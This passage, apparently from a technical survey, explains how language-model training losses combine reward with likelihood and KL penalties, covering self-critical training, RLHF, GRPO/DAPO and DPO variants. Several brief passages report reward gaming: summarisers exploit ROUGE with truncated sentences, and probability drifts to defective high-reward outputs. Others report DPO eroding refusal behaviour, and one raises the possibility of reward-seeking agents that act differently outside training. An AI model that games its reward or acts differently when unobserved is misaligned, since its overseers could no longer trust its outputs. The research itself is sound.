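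Later work kept the idea but changed the baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reports that a different baseline gives better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average reward of the sampled captions as the baseline. It trains in two separate stages, first on likelihood and then on reward.

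Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, combined the self-critical loss with likelihood:

loss = γ · [r(greedy) − r(sample)] · log p(sample) − (1 − γ) · log p(reference)

When the sample scores higher than the greedy output, the bracketed term is negative, so lowering the loss raises the sample's probability. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. γ was 0.9984. All reward training started from the best likelihood-trained model.

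Paulus and colleagues' main dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs about 287,000 training articles with summaries averaging 53 tokens. To check the automatic scores, they picked 100 test articles at random and recruited crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers saw each article, its reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing the source of each summary. Five people scored every summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

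| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on reward alone produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, truncated sentences. One, about a Formula 1 race, began well and then broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.00 for the mixed-loss model's summary and 41.58 for the likelihood model's. ROUGE-L measures matching words and has no specific penalty for an unfinished sentence. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

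The mixture kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 without losing readability. It scored only 0.28 points higher than likelihood training on readability and 0.31 points higher on relevance, and Paulus and colleagues give no significance test. The 2.6-point fall in readability under reward alone is much harder to attribute to chance. Readable summaries could still be inaccurate. The mixture's summary of the race, for example, wrongly described Jenson Button as another driver's teammate.

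### When the likelihood term is needed

A weak reward explains part of this result. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reanalysed the ratings collected by Paulus and colleagues and found that ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. They then trained their own models and had three English speakers rate summaries of 50 articles. With ROUGE-L as the reward, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. They write that all their reward-trained models used the mixed loss, but they don't give the coefficient for the ROUGE-L model.

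They also tried a reward that combined ROUGE-L with how well a question-answering program could find facts from the article in the summary. Readability stayed at 6.96 and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, left out the likelihood term. Their reward, BERTScore, gives credit for words similar in meaning to those in the reference summary. It measures similarity with BERT, a network trained to predict missing words, so the reward uses some of what a predictive model has learned. On CNN/Daily Mail, judges found this model's summaries more fluent than those of the model trained on the mixture of ROUGE and likelihood in 54.0% of comparisons, and less fluent in 31.7%.

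### Why the coefficients look extreme

With γ = 0.9984, the likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016. This weight looks negligible only because the two losses have different scales, as Li and colleagues point out. In the likelihood term, the log-probability of each reference token has weight 1. In the reward term, the log-probability of each sampled token is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores. If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and that difference is 0.05, equal coefficients would give each reference token 20 times the weight of each sampled token.

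At γ = 0.9984, the reward term is instead about 31 times as strong on any one sample. But its updates change sign from sample to sample and partly cancel, while the likelihood updates always raise the probability of text that people wrote. A small coefficient on the likelihood term can therefore have a large effect over many updates.

The reward's units also matter. If ROUGE ran from 0 to 100, the same balance would need a γ of about 0.86. The balance also depends on how much rewards vary between a model's samples, which differs between tasks and changes during training. Li and colleagues tuned γ to 0.998 for one-sentence summaries and adopted 0.9984 for CNN/Daily Mail. These correspond to λ values of about 0.0020 and 0.0016, roughly a tenth of Google's 0.017.

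After changing the reward, Scialom and colleagues got better results with γ = 0.5 than with 0.9984. They conclude that with a better reward, the likelihood loss is no longer needed to keep summaries readable. The lower γ does not support this, because it gives the likelihood loss more weight.

A simple example shows how little protection a small λ gives in principle. Suppose the data contain output A 90% of the time and B 10%, with rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. A defective output C never occurs in the data but earns a reward of 1. For a model that can represent any distribution, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives each output in the data the probability

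p(y) = λ · (frequency of y in the data) / (ν − r(y))

The constant ν makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it cannot be lower than the highest available reward, which here is 1. If the probabilities of A and B sum to less than 1 at ν = 1, the rest goes to C.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.017 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |

C gets no probability while λ is above 0.57, and its probability grows steadily as λ falls below that. Actual training with small coefficients may not reach this result, because it starts from a likelihood-trained model and stops fairly early, and the model may never sample C. The starting point and the length of training can therefore matter as much as λ.

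### Does reward training only sharpen the model?

If a model can learn only from outputs it samples, reward may do little more than raise the probability of outputs that were already likely. Choshen and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation. Training with a BLEU-based reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every output a reward of 1 instead, whatever its quality, raised it to 30.72.

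Even a constant reward can change a model, although its updates cancel on average. Each update raises the probability of whatever word the model sampled, usually one that was already likely, and the model then samples that word more often. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability on the most likely words the peakiness effect. They suspect that this effect, rather than the information in the reward, produces much of the gain.

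They also simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The best word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In the real system, when the correct word was not already the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

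In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with experiments that varied how much the model had left to learn. When they applied reward to the same talks the model had already trained on, the best method gained only about 0.5 BLEU, so small effects like those Choshen and colleagues found were to be expected. They then took a model trained on other texts and used reward to adapt it to the talks.

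| Training on the talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| The same, minus an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the distribution peakier than any other method but brought no improvement, so peakiness cannot explain the gains in this experiment. The baseline helped by making some rewards negative. Sampling more varied outputs also moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks.

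Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept part of the objection, agreeing that all these methods would fail if training started from random weights. In their experiments, likelihood training on the reference translations also beat every form of reward training. They think reward is most useful when people can judge translations but no reference translations exist.

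## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as reward plus prediction

RLHF suits tasks where people can compare answers but nobody has written a reference answer to copy. Its loss combines the reward with a KL penalty for diverging from a model trained with a likelihood loss. Some systems also add an ordinary likelihood loss on pretraining text.

### From comparisons to a penalised reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. Its loss for each pair of answers is

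−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The contractor preferred y_w to y_l, and σ converts the difference in reward into the probability of that choice. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer. The reward model therefore also trains on a likelihood loss, with human choices as its data.

Reinforcement learning then raises the average of the same penalised reward that Stiennon and colleagues used, where p_ref is the frozen reference model:

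R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is β · KL(p ‖ p_ref), the KL penalty. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the policy gives each one twice the probability the reference model does. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × ln 2, or 1.39. The answer needs 1.39 more reward to offset this, which corresponds to contractors preferring it by odds of 4 to 1.

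Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had used the same penalised reward on GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In some tasks, contractors judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

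Runs with the same β that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence instead of a fixed β. They raised β whenever the divergence was above the target and lowered it whenever the divergence was below.

### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the objective is

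J = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the policy that maximises J in four steps:

1. Add the term λ · (1 − Σ p(y)), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivative with respect to p(y) is then r(y) − β · log [p(y) / p_ref(y)] − β − λ.
2. Set the derivative to zero and solve for the logarithm: log [p(y) / p_ref(y)] = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β.
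3. Take the exponential of both sides: p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · c, where c is the same for every output.
4. Choose c so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The result is the tilted distribution:

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

J is strictly concave, so p\* is its only maximum. At p\*, the penalised reward equals β · log Z for every output, so shifting probability from one output to another cannot increase J.

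Suppose the reference model gives output A a probability of 70%, B 29% and C 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 1.83 | 3.58 |

At a moderate β, the most probable output is B, which is neither the most probable output under the reference model nor the one with the highest reward. An output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, however high its reward. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the distribution, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z.

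Taking logarithms of the formula for p\* gives r(y) = β · log p\*(y) − β · log p_ref(y) + β · log Z. Direct preference optimisation starts from this equation and trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Substituting it into J makes the two p_ref terms cancel, leaving

J = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. RLHF therefore fits a model to a target distribution, as likelihood training does, but it uses the reverse KL and has no ready-made samples from the target. Fan shows that minimizing the forward KL to the same target leads to reward-weighted regression on samples from the reference model. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models with equal training budgets, this method did about as well as the standard methods.

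### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises. The tilted distribution has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, propose treating it as an actual Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and p\* is the posterior.

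Treating reward as evidence is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Let r(y) be the log of the probability that text y is inoffensive, and let β be 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and p\* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Conditional training, which labels good and bad text during pretraining, is meant to produce the same kind of distribution. A smaller β makes a given reward count as stronger evidence. With β = 0.5, for example, the evidence is the probability squared, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive.

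At β = 1, log Z is the log-probability that a sample from the reference model passes the test. A KL divergence is never negative, so the identity for J implies that the RLHF objective cannot exceed log Z. Statisticians call such an objective an evidence lower bound, and they maximize it in variational inference to approximate posteriors that would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

This reading explains why reward alone makes a model collapse onto the highest-scoring outputs: without the penalty, no prior keeps probability on the others. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would answer every request for a story with the same story. With the penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on everything the reference model might have written.

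When automatic checks give every correct answer the same reward, many outputs often tie for the highest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case. Reward alone does not distinguish between correct answers, so the result depends on accidents of training. With the KL penalty, correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the reference model is right 30% of the time, the tilted distribution is right 76% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model conditional on being correct, though wrong answers keep some probability for any β above zero.

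Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for RLHF's success. They underrate the reward, which determines how the target differs from the reference model. They also infer the outcome of actual runs from the optimum of reward training, but those runs may stop well short of it. Chen and colleagues, for example, mostly found little change when they removed the divergence penalty.

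### How close training gets to the posterior

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a trained policy was from the optimum in a case where they knew the reward exactly. They trained a model with 124 million parameters to write text that a sentiment classifier would score as positive. They estimated the best attainable reward at a given KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy was still well below the optimum. Much longer training closed most of the gap. The check was impractical at large divergences because reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples, or about 22,000 per prompt at a KL of 10.

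More training cannot remove every gap between the policy and p\*, because the network may be unable to represent p\*. The reverse KL then determines which approximation is best, and it tends to favour those that concentrate on the most likely outcomes under p\*. Fan adds that practical algorithms optimise substitutes for J, and he does not claim that they reach the optimum of J. The Bayesian reading describes the target of training, but a policy can miss that target, or the target itself can be wrong because the reward is faulty.

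Korbak and colleagues note further gaps in their theory. It does not explain why expected reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during RLHF, and it gives little guidance on choosing β. For a reward model fitted to comparisons, exp(r/β) is not the probability of any event, so nothing outside the experiment determines how strongly the reward should count as evidence.

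It is also unclear what kind of computation produces the tilted probabilities. RLHF might leave a predictive model that behaves as if it had observed some condition, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and treats as plausible but uncertain. Alternatively, RLHF might produce an agent that pursues high reward. A model that predicts what a very helpful person would write needs some machinery for working out how that person would plan. Training might later discard the rest of the prediction and let this machinery choose the output directly. The two kinds of model could give the same answers in training and different ones elsewhere, so the formula for p\* doesn't determine which one RLHF has produced.

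### The three terms of the InstructGPT loss

The full objective of Ouyang and colleagues adds a likelihood term to the penalised reward:

average over the policy's outputs of [r(x, y) − β · log (p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x))] + γ · average over pretraining text of log p(text)

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each batch of samples can change the policy. "PPO" also refers to the models trained with the pretraining coefficient γ set to 0, and "PPO-ptx" refers to those trained with the pretraining term. The KL weight β was 0.02, and γ was 27.8 for PPO-ptx. The size of γ depends on the scales of the terms, as with the much smaller coefficients in earlier translation and summarisation systems, so it does not mean that pretraining text mattered 28 times as much as reward.

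Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because RLHF had damaged abilities that the contractors' comparisons did not measure. The table shows results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, on four standard tests with some solved examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic from a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
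| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With solved examples in the prompt, the pretraining term restored all of the lost score on two tests and about three quarters of it on the other two. Without the examples, the recovery was less complete. The SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and recovered to 59.9, but the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. A separate model trained on the contractors' example answers without reward scored 15.8 on DROP, which suggests that reward was not the main cause of the decline on that test.

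Contractors' preferences, which RLHF optimises for, were about the same with and without the pretraining term, but the models trained with it gave fewer true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Among the smallest models, 54.6% of PPO's answers were true, compared with 29.7% for PPO-ptx and 31.2% for GPT-3. Among the largest, the figures were 75.5% for PPO, 71.2% for PPO-ptx and 28.4% for GPT-3. One plausible reason is that web text contains the misconceptions, and a likelihood loss raises the probability of false statements along with true ones.

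The term also made training more stable. In the smaller models, every run without it diverged once the learning rate passed a certain point, and runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. Training used eight pieces of pretraining text for each answer sampled from the policy, which doubled the training time. With four pieces per answer, the prediction loss on pretraining text often rose during training even though the objective penalized it. The protection also did not last indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

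### Why a larger KL weight was no substitute

Ouyang and colleagues tested the simplest alternative to adding a pretraining term, which is to strengthen the KL penalty. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, they removed the pretraining term, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised the penalty's coefficient β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Raising the pretraining coefficient γ to 20 or more restored both scores, with a smaller loss of reward.

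The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term in place. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with a β of 0 or 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. When β is 0, nothing in the loss keeps the policy's answers to users close to the supervised model's, and a β of 2 keeps them so close that the reward can barely change them.

The two terms constrain the policy on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the policy's own answers to prompts from the reinforcement learning stage. It rises when the policy writes something to which the reference model assigns a low probability. The pretraining loss uses text that people wrote, and it rises when the policy assigns that text a low probability. If the model is losing its ability to translate French and hardly any prompts ask for translation, the KL penalty may barely change. The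 pretraining loss will rise if the corpus contains enough French and translated text. InstructGPT's prompts were more than 96% English, and about 57% of them asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The KL penalty preserves the supervised model's behaviour as an assistant, including its mistakes, whereas the pretraining loss favours the mix of styles found on the web. This difference may be why Ouyang and colleagues needed both, although their experiments measured the effects without isolating the mechanism.

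Choosing γ involves a trade-off. Developers of a later family of chat models with up to 14 billion parameters found that too large a γ considerably impeded learning from the reward, while too small a γ hardly reduced the damage to other abilities. With their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not coding and mathematics, so its failure to protect reading comprehension in InstructGPT is not a general rule. Developers who start from someone else's model may lack its pretraining text. Some compute this term on supervised example answers instead, which ties the policy to demonstrations rather than web text.

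### Reasoning training with and without the penalty

From 2025, much reinforcement learning for language models shifted from human preferences to automatic checks of mathematics and code. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to each question and weights each answer in the policy gradient by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, with rewards of 1 for right and −1 for wrong, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes GRPO as optimising the same combination of expected reward and KL penalty as RLHF.

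*DAPO* (2025) presents a variant whose objective has no KL term. Supporters of dropping the KL penalty argue that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, in which a model naturally moves far from its starting point. They can also argue that the penalty is less necessary when a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Ziegler and colleagues supported the penalty partly because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but such a program works equally well however unusual the reasoning is.

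DAPO still limits individual updates. Like PPO, it compares each token's new probability with its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the sample. Once the ratio of the two passes a bound, the loss gives no further incentive to move in that direction. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports DAPO's upper bound as 1.28. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in one round, but after ten such rounds it can reach almost 12%. The bound limits the size of each step but, unlike a KL penalty, does not penalize the total distance from the original model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing the KL penalty promotes exploration, but warns that the policy may then drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

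Others kept the penalty and changed the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy for falling entropy than DAPO's techniques or a higher sampling temperature. But the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, until it dominates the loss and the updates shrink. Wang and colleagues write that this stalls standard training with verifiable rewards after a few hundred steps. They describe a solution called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser.

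If each stage reached its optimum, the formula for the tilted distribution would give a first-stage policy proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second stage would produce a policy proportional to p_ref · exp(2r/β), and the k-th stage one proportional to p_ref · exp(kr/β). After k stages, resetting the reference would therefore have the same effect as dividing β by k. The resets keep each stage stable, but each one weakens the original model's influence, and with unlimited resets the target would again contain only the highest-scoring outputs.

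*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a fixed KL penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for both dialogue and programming. With the penalty, the divergence and the reward levelled off early. Without any constraint, the reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as the divergence shot up.

Their own method replaces the KL penalty with a likelihood loss on corrected answers. The reference model receives the policy's answer and repeats it with as few changes as possible, and the policy trains on this version if it earns a higher reward than the original. The reward kept rising even as the policy moved far from its starting point. In a second experiment, on a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding the corrections to DAPO raised the average score on four coding tests by a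 relative 30.8%. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this result compares training with corrections to training with no anchor. The corrections also give the policy better answers to copy, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from added stability.

*The Choice of Divergence* proposes keeping a penalty for departing from the original model but measuring the departure differently. One option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two KL divergences, one from the policy and one from the original model, each taken to an equal mixture of the two. The second is measured on the original model's outputs, so it can include answers that the policy has stopped giving. The usual KL penalty leaves those answers out because it is measured only on the policy's outputs.

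Use of the KL penalty remains mixed in 2026. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes one in its experiments on questions with checkable answers, but omits it from the main runs on other questions. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (November 2026) still gives expected reward minus a KL penalty as the standard objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

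## Preference losses with an imitation term

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The DPO loss can fall even while the preferred answers become less probable. Several methods try to correct this by adding an ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred answers, so that the model also imitates them.

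### A reward hidden in the policy

The formula for the tilted distribution p\*, solved for the reward, gives

r(x, y) = β · log [p\*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

When we substitute this into the reward model's loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the two log Z terms cancel, because Z depends only on the prompt. Putting the policy in training, p, in place of p\* gives the DPO loss:

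−log σ(β · log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)])

This is a likelihood loss whose data are human choices. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the ratio of y_w's probability to the other answer's has to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, from its value under the reference model before the implied chance that people prefer y_w reaches 73%.

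The gradient step raises log p(y_w) and lowers log p(y_l) with equal weight. That weight is β times the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair.

### How preferred answers lose probability

This loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the ratio grows fivefold, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from its initial value of 0.69 to 0.62. The lost probability goes to other answers, which do not appear in the loss.

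*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement", and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless because variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when they trained the much smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that rose most in probability.

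A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a context vector by a token vector. In their explanation, DPO pushes the context vector along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, presumably including negation, cancels out of that difference, and the remaining direction can align more closely with the vector for "Yes" than with the vector for "No".

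The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, training it on pairs of answers sampled from the model itself. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%.

### One comparison and three answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show the fault in a very small example. There are three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The reference model gives a and b the same probability, so the DPO loss reduces to

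log(1 + [p(b) / p(a)]^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever p(b) = 0 and p(a) is positive, regardless of how the probability is split between a and c.

| Policy | a | b | c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.675 |
| One DPO optimum | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| DPO plus −log p(a) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A perfect DPO solution can therefore be worse than the model it started from. Adding −log p(a) to the loss with any positive weight leaves only one optimum.

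The example shows an outcome that the loss permits, but training may not produce it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO's gradient would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave that of c unchanged, so the probability of a would approach 100% even without an imitation term. Real networks share parameters between answers, so training on "No" and "Never" could raise the probability of "Yes".

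### How pessimism turns into imitation

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to what the comparisons leave open. A comparison of a and b is compatible with any reward for c, so a policy can end up chasing a high reward that exists only because nobody collected data on c. They look instead for the policy that does best under an unfavourable guess about the rewards:

1. Score each policy p by its worst case. An imaginary opponent picks the reward model r that minimises η · [average r under p − average r under a baseline − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)] + (the likelihood loss of r on the comparisons). The opponent wants p to look bad but pays for contradicting human choices, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the data.
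2. Choose the policy with the best worst case. This means maximising over policies a quantity already minimised over reward models, which is impractical for a language model.
3. Swap the order, so that the reward model comes first and the policy responds to it. Swapping can change the answer in general. Here it does not, provided that the set of reward models is compact and the objective is suitably convex over it, because the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the policy.
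4. For a fixed r, the best response is the tilted distribution, whose penalised reward is β · log Z. It remains to minimise η · [β · log Z − average r under the baseline] + (the likelihood loss of r).
5. Write r in terms of its tilted distribution, as in the derivation of DPO. The log Z terms cancel, and the likelihood loss of r becomes the DPO loss.

Apart from a constant, the result is

DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log p(y | x) over preferred answers)

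The second term is an SFT loss. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They point out that β in plain DPO controls the size of each example's gradient, while the SFT term also changes its direction.

Their theorem compares the resulting policy with any target policy that the comparisons in the data cover. Coverage means that, for some finite C and every reward model in the class under consideration, the model's error on how far the target beats the baseline is at most C times its error on the reward differences between answers in the data. The data must be informative about good answers but need not cover bad ones such as c.

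If the true reward also belongs to the class, then with high probability the policy's expected true reward falls short of the target's by at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of comparisons. The constant grows with the complexity of the class, the target's KL divergence from the reference model, and C².

The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward, which makes it very loose. With rewards from 0 to 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is above 50 even in the most favourable case, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. The convexity condition holds for linear reward models but is not guaranteed for neural networks. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect the imitation term to help than as a guarantee for any particular model.

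In experiments the gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from Gemma, with the imitation term (RPO) and without it (DPO). RPO kept the log-probability of preferred answers notably higher than DPO did. GPT-4 judged answers to 150 test prompts per model and favoured RPO by 56% to 44% and by 54% to 46%. The standard error with so few prompts is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate corrected for length rose from 21.15% to 23.28% for the Mistral model and from 15.36% to 15.51% for the Gemma model. A variant that averaged the imitation term over tokens raised the Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45.3% to 49.9%, and left its score on basic Python problems at 54.2%.

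### Correct and incorrect reasoning

The clearest evidence that the imitation term helps comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled up to 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that reached a wrong answer. They then trained the model on the DPO loss plus the likelihood loss of the correct solution, averaged over its tokens. The trained model generated the pairs for the next round and was the reference model in that round. The table shows accuracy after one round.

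| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus imitation | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Doing SFT first did not make up for dropping the likelihood term from the loss. How much each term helped depended on the task. On GSM8K, combining DPO with imitation beat either alone by about 8 points or more. On MATH, DPO alone gave no improvement, and imitation alone came within a point of the combination. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone gave most of the gain. Further rounds of training raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6% after the fourth round.

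The imitation term can matter despite its small weight, because that weight does not shrink during training. In a 200-token solution, it gives each token's log-probability a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's weight starts at 0.05 with the β of 0.1 used on GSM8K, but it shrinks as the model learns to tell the two solutions apart. It falls to 0.005 once the model's implied probability of the right choice reaches 95%.

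This loss is now a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for it in TRL, a widely used training library.

### Imitation without a reference model

Other methods drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation but removes its limit on how far the policy can move during training. The likelihood loss then has to keep the policy from changing too much.

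SLiC-HF appeared at about the same time as DPO. Its loss, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

max(0, δ − log p(y_w | x) + log p(y_l | x)) − λ · log p(y\* | x)

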